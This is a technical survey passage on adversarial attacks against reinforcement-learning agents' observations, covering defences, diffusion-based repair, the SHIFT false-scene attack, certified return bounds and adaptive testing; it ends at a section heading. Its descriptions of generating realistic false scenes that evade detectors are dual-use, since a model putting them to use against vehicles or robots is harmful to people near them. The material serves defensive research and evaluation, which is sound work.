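z(s) = KL(π(o), π(s)) / KL(π(ν(s)), π(s))

where ν(s) is the most disruptive observation that 50 steps of PGD can find for s. The score is near 1 if showing o in state s would change the policy's action almost as much as the best attack. It is near 0 if an attacker in s would have had a much better choice. The weight of s is proportional to e raised to the power z(s).

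If the observation is true, s = o and the score is zero, so the belief gives the least weight to the possibility that nobody has altered the observation. Belaire and colleagues balance this by also maximising the ordinary return. The belief also can't strongly favour one state over another. If PGD really finds the worst observation, scores lie between 0 and 1, and no state can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. With two candidates, each has a weight of at least 27%.

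### Choosing among several policies

An agent can also start with several trained policies and find out while running which one works best. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROTECTED, a method that trains a small set of policies one after another. For each new policy, training looks for an attacker against which that policy outperforms every earlier one by as much as possible. The set may include a fast policy for weak or absent attacks and a steadier one for strong attacks.

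At run time, the agent picks one policy at random for each whole episode. It starts with equal probabilities and updates them with EXP3, a standard method for repeated choices whose rewards an opponent may influence:

1. The agent divides the episode's return by the probability with which it had picked that policy, and adds the result to that policy's running total.
2. It sets each policy's new probability in proportion to e^(η × total), where η controls how fast it adapts.

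The division compensates for the fact that the agent tries some policies less often than others. Over T episodes of length H, with rewards between 0 and 1 and K policies, the average expected shortfall relative to the best single policy in the set is at most

2H √(K log K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 5% would take nearly 13,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues found that the agent adapted much faster in practice, identifying the best policy within 800 episodes.

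The guarantee covers attackers that change over time, but it only compares the agent with the best single policy over the whole period. An attacker could wait until the agent settles on its fastest policy and then attack. The set may also contain no good policy. Liu and colleagues built a task with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies (1,024 for a ten-step episode) leaves a substantial gap against some attacker.

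On the usual robots, Liu and colleagues used five policies and report that three or fewer improved on earlier methods under PA-AD. On Ant, PROTECTED had a return of 5769 without attack and 4312 under PA-AD, compared with 5596 and 3164 for WocaR. Training PROTECTED took about twice as long as training WocaR or PA-ATLA.

Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot use hundreds of journeys under attack to find a safe policy, so they also tested PROTECTED without adaptation. The table gives average returns under PA-AD.

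| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 2387 | 3895 | 4148 | 2779 |
| A3B | 2580 | 4931 | 4478 | 3205 |
| PROTECTED without adaptation | 2210 | 4480 | 2331 | 3103 |
| PROTECTED with adaptation | 2896 | 5803 | 4411 | 4312 |

PROTECTED did worse than A3B on every robot without adaptation, but with adaptation it did better on all but HalfCheetah, where the two were about equal. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for PROTECTED with adaptation are identical to those Liu and colleagues had published, while Belaire and colleagues trained their own attackers for 500 episodes. Those attackers may have been weaker, since WocaR's Walker2d return under PA-AD was 3895 in Belaire and colleagues' tests and 2722 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

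PROTECTED also needs a trustworthy measure of return after each episode. A delivery company can get one by checking whether a parcel arrived, but a robot that calculates its reward from attacked sensors would learn from incorrect rewards.

### Rebuilding the scene with a diffusion model

For images, the strongest repair methods use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training covers a clean image with noise in small steps:

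xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ z

where z is random noise and βᵢ sets how much of it enters at step i. The network learns to predict the noise, which lets it run the steps backwards. An image generator starts from pure noise, whereas Sun and Zheng's DP-DQN starts from the attacked frame, adds a little noise and runs some of the steps backwards. This produces several cleaned frames, which serve as M in the cautious rule.

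The method works because changing pixels individually almost never produces a frame that the game could draw. The diffusion model has learned what real frames look like, so it moves the image back towards one. The model does not need to be given ε. Sun and Zheng trained DP-DQN at ε = 1/255 and tested the same policy at 15/255. Under the PA-AD attack, it scored 19.3 in Pong, where SA-DQN scored −20 and WocaR −21.

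In Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road, DP-DQN scored 28.8 in the same test, compared with 21.6 for WocaR and 0 for SA-DQN. The WocaR agent moved forward whatever it observed, which earns about 21. Without an attacker, DP-DQN also scored 28.8, while an ordinary DQN scored 34. A version of DP-DQN with a faster diffusion model came within about 3 points of the ordinary DQN. The diffusion model seems to account for most of DP-DQN's performance, at least in Pong, where it scored 18.8 without the cautious rule.

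DMBP, a 2024 method by Yang and Xu, uses recent observations to guide its repair of corrupted ones and can protect an existing policy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on a PPO agent in a highway simulator in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. The MAD attack reduced the unprotected agent's return from 23.3 to 2.7, but with DMBP the return fell only from 22.5 to 16.8. DMBP also worked against changes that norm budgets do not describe well. Blurring the frames in Pong left SA-DQN with a score of −20 and a DMBP agent with 20. Rotating the image by one degree left SA-DQN with −18 and DMBP with 14.6.

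Speed is a practical obstacle. Sun, Liu and colleagues' own attack took about 5 seconds to generate one image with a standard diffusion model and 0.2 seconds with a faster type. A defence's calculation is not exactly the same, but a robot that acts 20 times a second has only 0.05 seconds for each decision.

### False scenes that look real

Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that these defences look strong partly because the usual attacks, which add noise within a norm budget, hardly change what an image means. Even with a budget of 15/255, a driving scene shows its pedestrians in the same places, and a good denoiser can recover them. Their attack, SHIFT, instead generates a different scene, such as the same crossing without the pedestrian.

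They define four properties of a false observation. A "valid" state here is one that the environment can actually reach.

| Property | Condition | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The image lies within a small distance of some valid state | Error of an autoencoder trained on true frames |
| Changed meaning | The nearest valid state is not the true state | Indirectly, by how often the agent's action changes |
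| Agreement with history | The nearest valid state could follow the agent's last few observations | Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames |
| Faithfulness | The last few observations stay close to the true states | Two scores of how similar images look |

The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. It is a rough substitute for the actual condition, because a small pedestrian can vanish without much brightness moving.

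SHIFT trains a diffusion model on unattacked episodes to predict the next frame from recent frames and actions. During the attack, it steers the generated frame with two gradients. One lowers Q(s, π(o)), as in the critic attack, and the other keeps the frame realistic according to an autoencoder. The attacker knows the true state, the policy and any defence. SHIFT generates each frame to lower the Q-value of the current action and does not plan ahead as PA-AD does, so a stronger attack of this kind may exist.

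SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history. Its frames stay close to the real scene, but an object may disappear abruptly. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the false history that the agent has already observed. Its frames can form a consistent sequence in which, for instance, the car has already passed the crossing, but that sequence may end up far from the truth.

The table gives average returns over ten runs with every frame under attack. Without an attacker, an ordinary DQN scored 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim, a driving simulator.

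| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
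| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues summarise the loss as more than half of the return, which is true of most of these results. In Freeway, however, SA-DQN, WocaR and DMBP kept more than half of the ordinary agent's clean return under both versions. This is weak evidence that they resisted the attack, because an agent that always moves forward scores about the same.

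The diffusion defences did best against SHIFT-O in AirSim, keeping about half of the clean return, but SHIFT-I removed nearly all of that advantage. A denoiser that relies on past observations can correct little when those observations are also false.

In Doom, a shooting game, SHIFT-O did much less damage when it attacked fewer frames. Attacking every frame reduced each agent's return from about 75 to −116 or lower. When it attacked a quarter of the frames, every agent except WocaR still had a return of at least 55, including the one with no defence. SHIFT-I did more damage at the same nominal rate. It still generates frames between its attacks to keep the imaginary journey consistent, so the agent does not get true observations then either.

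These results are consistent with the earlier ones because SHIFT enlarges B(s) to include scenes that require different actions, whereas the defences were designed for a much smaller set.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors would detect the attacks. In Freeway, two detectors that monitor the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames caught PGD and PA-AD at 15/255 but missed them at 1/255, along with both versions of SHIFT. A third detector, designed to identify images made by diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. It was trained on ordinary generated frames, so a detector trained on SHIFT's output might do better.

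SHIFT also had the lowest autoencoder error of the attacks compared in Freeway, partly because it uses an autoencoder to reduce this kind of error.

None of the attacks studied does well on all three of changing an observation's meaning, agreeing with history and staying faithful. Norm-bounded noise with a small budget agrees with history and stays faithful but hardly changes the meaning. SHIFT-O gives up some agreement with history, and SHIFT-I gives up faithfulness. Whether an attack can achieve all three is an open question.

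### Attacks designed to be statistically undetectable

Illusory attacks must meet a stricter condition than SHIFT's agreement with history, which requires only that each new observation be possible after the previous ones. In an illusory attack, whole sequences of observations must occur as often as they would without an attacker.

Suppose a ball in a game bounces left or right with equal probability. If an attacker always shows it bouncing left, each bounce is possible on its own. But the chance of 20 left bounces in a row is about one in a million, so counting the bounces would expose the attack. An illusory attacker must also show left and right bounces in a realistic mixture.

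The total variation distance between the distributions of normal and attacked observation sequences limits every detector that uses only observations. The share of attacked episodes a detector catches, minus the share of normal episodes it wrongly flags, cannot exceed that distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, no such detector can catch more than 11% of attacked episodes. If the distance is zero, no such detector can do better than guessing.

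Keeping a set of possible states does not solve this. In the earlier two-state task, where the attacker always reports the wrong state, both states always remain in M. But the condition also restricts the attacker, who cannot use any harmful sequence that would be too rare in normal operation. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, the method does not scale to images, which is why SHIFT uses approximate measures instead.

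### When the false observation is plausible

When an attacker shows the agent a false but plausible scene, the defender needs either information the attacker does not control or a way to act safely without it. Natural proposals include independent sensors, checks that observations are physically consistent, and safe fallback actions. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested none of these against SHIFT, so the argument for them is based on how the attacks work.

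An independent sensor should be most useful against SHIFT-I. Sun, Liu and colleagues note that even one true state would expose the attack's imaginary journey, if it arrived before the harm was done. For example, radar could show that the crossing is still ahead when the camera shows it behind. The agent may not be able to tell which sensor is wrong, but the disagreement may be enough reason to slow down. The sensors also have to be independent in practice, because an attacker can make them agree if both send their data through the same compromised computer.

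Checks against physics are better suited to SHIFT-O. At 20 frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between frames, so one who vanishes from the middle of a crossing between two frames has not walked out of view. The check has to allow for pedestrians passing behind a van, and it needs software that tracks objects reliably.

The agent can also check whether observations are consistent with its own actions. SHIFT-I ignores the agent's latest action when it generates a frame, which allows a wider range of false scenes. A car that has just braked hard might therefore observe a scene in which it hasn't slowed down. An attacker who knew about this check could take the action into account, but would then have fewer false scenes to choose from.

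When an observation fails a check, the agent needs a fallback that does not depend on it. A slow delivery robot can usually stop, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and a drone needs somewhere to land. False alarms also matter more here than in a system that only cleans the image. At 20 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would trigger the fallback every 50 seconds on average. An attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle could set off the alarm on purpose, so the operator has to count unnecessary stops as part of the damage.

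## Proving a lower bound on return under attack

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful observations. For example, SA-DQN in BankHeist withstood PGD but not PA-AD. A certificate is a proof that covers every observation in B(s), so it also applies to attacks not yet invented.

A proof about an episode gives a lower bound on the return that holds even if the attacker changes some of the agent's actions, whereas a proof about a single decision shows that no permitted observation changes the action in one state.

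### Bounding a network's output

Interval bound propagation, which RADIAL uses in training, can also prove that an action will not change. Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5. A small network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and computes Q(left) = 2h₁ − h₂ and Q(right) = h₂ + 1. The table follows the possible values through the network when the attacker may change each input by at most ε.

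| Quantity | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h₁ | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Q(left) | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.1 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| Q(right) | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.9 |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible Q(left) is 1.9 and the highest possible Q(right) is 1.7, so the agent goes left whatever the attacker does. At ε = 0.2, the ranges overlap, so the proof fails. The agent still goes left, because Q(left) − Q(right) equals 4x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.2. The ranges overlap only because the method bounds each neuron separately. A failed proof therefore does not show that a successful attack exists.

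Lütjens, Everett and How used bounds of this kind in CARRL, which takes the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value while the agent runs. The bounds are tight enough only for small observations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee concerns the network's estimate of Q. If the network overrates a dangerous action, a correct bound on that estimate is not a correct bound on the actual return.

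### From single actions to a whole episode

The action certification rate is the share of steps at which such a proof succeeds. If it succeeds at every step of an episode and the task has no randomness, the return under attack equals the clean return. A lower rate, even one close to 100%, gives no bound on the return. If the proof has an independent 99% chance of succeeding at each step, the chance that it succeeds at all 1,000 steps of an episode is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A 50% chance would require a rate of about 99.93%.

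Steps are not independent, and the rate can also make a policy look worse than it is. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how large a perturbation each decision in Pong could provably withstand. The figure was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, when the paddle's movements hardly matter, and rose sharply as the ball approached the agent's paddle. In another task, the unproved 1% of steps might include the one at the edge of a cliff. The rate also covers only states that the agent visits without an attacker, and a single changed action can lead the agent to other states.

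Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the greedy worst-case reward along with RADIAL. At each step, the program uses bounds on the network's outputs to find the actions an attacker might cause, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. The total reward for the episode reflects the consequences of changed actions, which the certification rate does not measure.

This total is only an estimate, and it can be too high. Suppose the bounds allow either action at both decisions in the earlier cliff task. The program takes the detour, as the critic attack does, and reports a return of 5, although the worst sequence ends in a fall and a return of −10. Loose bounds can also make the estimate too low.

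### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues bound the return directly. Their agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number it observes, both in training and in use. The attacker has a budget B for the combined ℓ2 norm of its perturbations over an episode, and can divide it among the steps in any way.

Suppose that, without an attacker, the noisy agent achieves some result with probability p, such as a return of at least 10. Under any attacker within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

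Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

A one-step task shows where the formula comes from. The agent succeeds if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. For a success rate of p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the true value. The attacker uses its whole budget B to raise that number, which brings it B/σ standard deviations closer to the threshold. Kumar and colleagues proved that an attack can't lower the success rate further on any other task or policy with the same p, B and σ, so the formula is the best possible bound from those three values alone.

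A bound on the average return takes four steps.

1. The noisy agent plays many episodes without an attacker, and the program records the returns.
2. For each possible return x, the program estimates the probability of earning at least x, and lowers the estimate to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, subtracting 0.014 at every x is enough.
3. The formula lowers each probability again to allow for the attacker.
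4. The program adds up the lowered probabilities, weighted by the gaps between possible returns.

Suppose an agent can score only 0, 10 or 20. The table leaves out the sampling error.

| B/σ | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of 20 | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 2.9 |

The guarantee holds only for the noisy agent. An operator who switches off the noise to improve performance loses it.

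### An attacker who reacts to earlier steps

Cohen and colleagues proved the formula for image classifiers in 2019 by comparing two normal distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true image and the other on the altered image. In an episode, however, the agent's first action may reveal the noise added to its first observation. The attacker can then push the second observation up if that noise was positive and down if it was negative. The two noisy observations together no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, so the classifier proof does not apply.

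Kumar and colleagues' proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before the last perturbations is fixed, the remaining noise is again normally distributed, and only the total size of those perturbations matters. In the worst possible task, the attacker can therefore move the last step's budget one step earlier without weakening the attack. Repeating the argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, which leaves the one-step task. On a real task, an attacker would usually do better to wait for an important moment, so the true loss is often smaller than the bound allows.

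CROP includes a similar method, which adds noise throughout the episode and bounds a percentile of the return, such as the median. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CROP's proof does not cover an attacker who adapts. The attacker in CROP has a budget of ε at each step, so its total ℓ2 budget over H steps is at most ε√H. CROP's percentile bound is the same formula with B = ε√H, so Kumar and colleagues' theorem appears to prove that the bound also holds against an attacker who adapts.

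### Searching every episode an attacker could cause

CROP's other bound on the return does cover adaptive attackers, because it relies on proofs about single actions that hold whatever happened earlier. At each step, the agent averages its Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest output is 0 and its highest is 1. The action cannot change if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is below

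r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

For q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.13σ. A larger σ multiplies the bracket by more, but the added noise also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so an intermediate σ is best.

The same formula, with the third-best or a lower-ranked action in place of the second, gives the budget needed to make the policy choose that action. Starting from one initial state, the program follows every action that an attacker with budget ε could cause, returning to earlier states to try the alternatives. The lowest return it finds is the certified bound. This avoids the weakness of the greedy estimate, but the number of branches can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 30 steps give more than a billion episodes. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only 200 steps ahead in Atari games and 10 in CartPole and the Highway driving simulator. The method also works only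 for tasks without randomness, and each bound covers only one starting state.

Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of sampling error in each state that the attacker might alter. With N such states, the overall confidence is 0.95ᴺ, which drops below one half at N = 14. They expect N to be small because attackers can usually alter only a few steps, but their threat model allows an attack at every step. A stricter test that allows a 0.025% chance of error in each of 200 states would keep overall confidence at about 95%, and would raise the smallest gap between q₁ and q₂ that allows a proof only from 0.024 to 0.041.

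### Certified returns beside attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues tested their agents against an attack that uses its budget only at steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. In CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, an undefended agent's return under this attack was lower than the smoothed agent's certified return, which is a lower bound on its return under any attack within the budget.

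The smoothed agent's return under attack was far above its certified lower bound. The bound may be loose for these games, or the attack may have been weak. The attack computed its perturbations by averaging over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single sample, so a perturbation that works on average can fail at a given step.

The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The proof allows for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward, but in Pong each point starts almost afresh.

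Wu and colleagues compared their search with a ten-step PGD attack. The certified return equalled the return under attack over a wide range of budgets. In those cases, the worst-case return from that starting state is known exactly, apart from sampling error, and no stronger attack is possible within the budget. But in Highway, the two returns clearly differed for RADIAL and CARRL agents at large σ. In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small budgets.

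The strongest certificates came from Freeway. With a budget of 1.2 per frame, a RADIAL agent was guaranteed a return of at least 2 over the 200 steps. For comparison, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level uses a budget of 0.33. But RADIAL and SA-DQN agents kept their clean return even at σ = 4, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An agent can earn reward in Freeway by moving forward whatever it observes, so these agents may be easy to certify partly because they make little use of the image.

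### Certificates for a designer who wants to avoid risk

A high average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, therefore certify the exponential utility of the return R:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

For small β, this utility is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance. A policy that earns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing has an average return of 9, but at β = −0.6 its utility is only 3.8. A policy that always earns 5 has a utility of 5.

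Their method extends the one in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which uses optimisation to find a lower bound on the average return. The optimisation searches all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one for the distribution with the lowest utility. These include every distribution the attacker can cause, as well as some it cannot, so the result is a valid lower bound. The search is practical because it can be reduced to an equivalent problem with only two unknowns.

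Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, because an early error affects everything after it. That reason is not enough on its own, since a later attack might do more harm. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same limit on the change in any probability even when the attacker spreads the budget over the whole episode, so the assumption seems harmless for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets in the experiments.

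The experiments used Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary policies, especially at large attack budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason. The agent pays 2 to repair a worn machine, or 5 if it waits until the machine fails. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a reading that understates the wear is less likely to make it miss the repair, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

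Li, Panda and Xiang ran no attacks alongside these bounds, so nobody knows how tight they are. Their formula suggests that many of the bounds guarantee little. For an ℓ1 budget of ε, the distance between the attacked and unattacked distributions can be as large as 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. On Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, this maximum is already 0.95, so the calculation assumes the attacker can move 95% of the probability to the worst outcomes. The advantage of cautious policies at large budgets may therefore come mostly from having milder worst outcomes even without an attack.

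### What a certificate costs

Policy smoothing needs many episodes before deployment but hardly any extra computation afterwards. Based on Kumar and colleagues' timings, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour in CartPole, nearly four hours in Freeway and 11 to 13 hours in full Pong. A physical robot with 50-second episodes would have to run continuously for almost six days. CROP's search took from a few hours to five days. Its agent also has to average 10,000 network outputs before each action, which took 2 to 9 seconds on Wu and colleagues' machines, far too slow for a robot.

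Noise also lowers the clean return, and the amount an agent tolerates varies greatly by task. Wu and colleagues recommend a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03 for most agents in Pong. At σ = 0.03 over 500 steps, 10,000 episodes are enough to certify the median return only for budgets up to about 0.005 per frame, which is little more than changing one pixel by one grey level.

The usual attacks on robots are also far larger than these methods can cover. On Hopper, an attacker may change each of 11 numbers by 0.075 at every step, for a total ℓ2 budget of 7.9 over 1,000 steps. To keep B/σ at 1, the agent would have to add noise of nearly eight standard deviations to every number it observes and still balance on one leg. With a more realistic σ of 0.25, the same guarantee covers a full-strength attack on only one step.

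## Testing a defended policy against attacks built for it

Certificates cover only small budgets, so most claims that a robot policy is robust still depend on attacks that failed to harm it, and are only as strong as those attacks. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and an adaptive evaluation is a test that includes such attacks.

Testing a defence with attacks built for it, called adaptive attacks, comes from work on image classifiers. It was rare among those proposing defences in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that this was not enough. They re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had already been tested with some adaptive attack, but stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of all thirteen,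 in most cases to that of an undefended classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Often the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that could be highest at an image the classifier still labelled correctly. Sun and colleagues rule out the same fault in attacks on agents by requiring an "optimal formulation". One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. This makes the output jump at tiny changes of input, so gradients no longer lead to images that the classifier mislabels, although such images still exist.

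No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor each one to the defence being tested.

### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

A tester can check an attack on a classifier by giving the classifier the altered image, and one wrong label proves that the attack works. An attack on an agent is harder to check because the agent may earn a low return in one episode through bad luck. The tester has to average the return over many episodes, and the average is still noisy.

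The strongest attackers of agents must themselves be trained, and that training can fail. When it does, the policy's return stays high, just as it would if the policy were robust. Defended policies probably make this failure more likely, because an untrained attacker's near-random noise affects them even less than undefended ones.

The tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 fit this explanation. Against ordinary PPO agents without memory, their learned attack, SA-RL, did more damage than the per-step RS attack on all four robots. Against their best defended agents, which were recurrent and trained with ATLA and a smoothness penalty, RS did more damage on two of the four. On Walker2d, these agents scored 3239 under RS and 3663 under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, they scored 4806 under RS and 5058 under SA-RL. SA-RL can show the agent any observation that RS can, so a fully trained SA-RL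 attacker should do at least as much damage as RS. The HalfCheetah gap may be due to chance, but the Walker2d result already suggested that a stronger attack existed.

### What PA-AD did to the defences of early 2021

Sun and colleagues introduced that attack, PA-AD, later in the year. On Ant, SA-PPO had a return of 2511 under the strongest attack of early 2021, and ATLA with the smoothness penalty had 3765. Under PA-AD with the same budget, their returns fell to −1296 and 220. The table gives the results for all four robots.

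| Robot | Defence | Clean return | Lowest return, early 2021 | Return under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3705 | 1076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA with penalty | 3291 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4487 | 2908 | 1042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA with penalty | 3842 | 3239 | 1224 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3632 | 3028 | 2512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA with penalty | 6157 | 4806 | 2576 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4292 | 2511 | −1296 |
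| Ant | ATLA with penalty | 5359 | 3765 | 220 |

Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD uses the policy's gradients, so it represents a better-informed attacker. The earlier figures are still not valid estimates of the worst case, because the worst case allows for any attacker within the budget.

The new attack also cut ATLA's lead over SA-PPO on HalfCheetah from 1778 points to 64, which is far less than the uncertainty in ATLA's average. ATLA had seemed much better mostly because the earlier attacks were weak.

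PA-ATLA trains the agent against PA-AD. Under that attack, its return was 2986 on Ant. On Hopper it was 2521, about twice ATLA's. But SA-RL, which PA-ATLA had not trained against, cut its Hopper return to 1529. Based on each agent's lowest return on Hopper, PA-ATLA's gain over ATLA was 297 points, compared with 1289 under PA-AD alone.

Sun and colleagues also ranked the agents by their average return across five attacks. This average is a poor measure of safety. SA-PPO averaged 2855 on Ant, although the PA-AD attack made its return negative. Adding another weak attack would raise the average without changing the agent.

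### No attack is always the strongest

In a 2026 conference paper, Li, Lv and colleagues ran six attacks on agents trained by five methods. The table shows which attack did the most damage in each case and the agent's return under that attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | SA-RL, 79 | PA-AD, 336 | SA-RL, −213 | PA-AD, −3107 |
| SA-PPO | PA-AD, 1286 | PA-AD, 997 | SA-RL, 1443 | PA-AD, 2355 |
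| RADIAL | SA-RL, 993 | SA-RL, 426 | RS, 1327 | SA-RL, 2364 |
| WocaR | RS, 1171 | PA-AD, 1064 | SA-RL, 2270 | PA-AD, 1830 |
| BARPO | RS, 1340 | PA-AD, 2699 | PA-AD, 3181 | PA-AD, 2825 |

PA-AD was the strongest attack in ten of the twenty cases, SA-RL in seven and RS in three. A tester who ran only PA-AD would have measured 1353 points for the RADIAL agent on Walker2d, three times its score under SA-RL.

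The best defence can also depend on the attack. Among the defended agents on Ant, SA-PPO had the highest return under SA-RL, at 4227, and RADIAL had the highest under PA-AD, at 3261. BARPO didn't lead under either attack, but its lowest return, 2825, was higher than the lowest return of any other defended agent.

On Hopper, the BARPO agent scored 1340 points under the RS attack, 1728 under SA-RL and 1908 under PA-AD. These returns varied too little between episodes for chance to explain the gap between RS and SA-RL. At least one learned attacker therefore failed to find the strongest attack, and the BARPO agent's true worst case may be well below 1340.

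### The same defence in different papers

Scores from different papers are not comparable. For ordinary PPO on Hopper, the 2021 papers report a return of 636 under SA-RL and 160 under PA-AD. Li, Lv and colleagues found 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD, with the same budget and almost the same clean return. PA-AD is therefore the much stronger attack on this agent in the older results, but the ranking is reversed in the newer ones.

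The disagreement is larger for defended agents. Under PA-AD, SA-PPO on Ant earned a reward of −1296 in 2021 and 2355 in 2026. For WocaR on Walker2d under the same attack, Belaire and colleagues reported 3895, Liu and colleagues 2722, and Li, Lv and colleagues 1064.

These measurements come from different agents, because Li, Lv and colleagues trained new ones with the original authors' code and tuned the strength of each defence. Their SA-PPO agent on Ant also had a higher clean return than the old one, 5367 compared with 4292. The new agent may be more robust, or the attackers of 2026 may have learned less well. Running both sets of attackers on both sets of agents would settle the question, provided everyone published their trained networks.

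Until then, readers can compare defences only within a single test that used the same attacks, with the same effort, on each one. If a paper copies another defence's score from the paper that introduced it, the difference in scores reflects the attacks as much as the defences.

### A procedure for testing

The following order of work avoids most of these problems.

1. Fix the threat model: the perturbation set, the budget, the steps at which the attacker may act, and what it knows about the defence. SHIFT, for example, falls outside the threat model of a defence built for small pixel changes.
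2. Include every component of the defence in the attack, even one that runs before the policy or has a memory of its own.
3. Run several per-step attacks and at least two kinds of learned attacker, with several random seeds and settings for each learned one. Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those used in training, and tried two levels of exploration bonus.
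4. Train each attacker until the agent's return stops falling. If it is still falling when training ends, the result is only a record of how long the tester was willing to wait.
5. Vary ε, and include a value far above the one in the claim. An attacker who may show anything should reduce the policy's return at least to that of an agent with no observations.
6. Retest the most damaging attacker on fresh episodes.
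7. Report the results for every agent trained, not just one.

An attacker's training curve can flatten when the attacker has found only a mediocre attack, which is why the third step uses several seeds. If ten attackers trained from different seeds all end near the same return, a much stronger attack of that kind is less likely to exist than if one of the ten did far more damage than the rest.

### Attacking the whole defence

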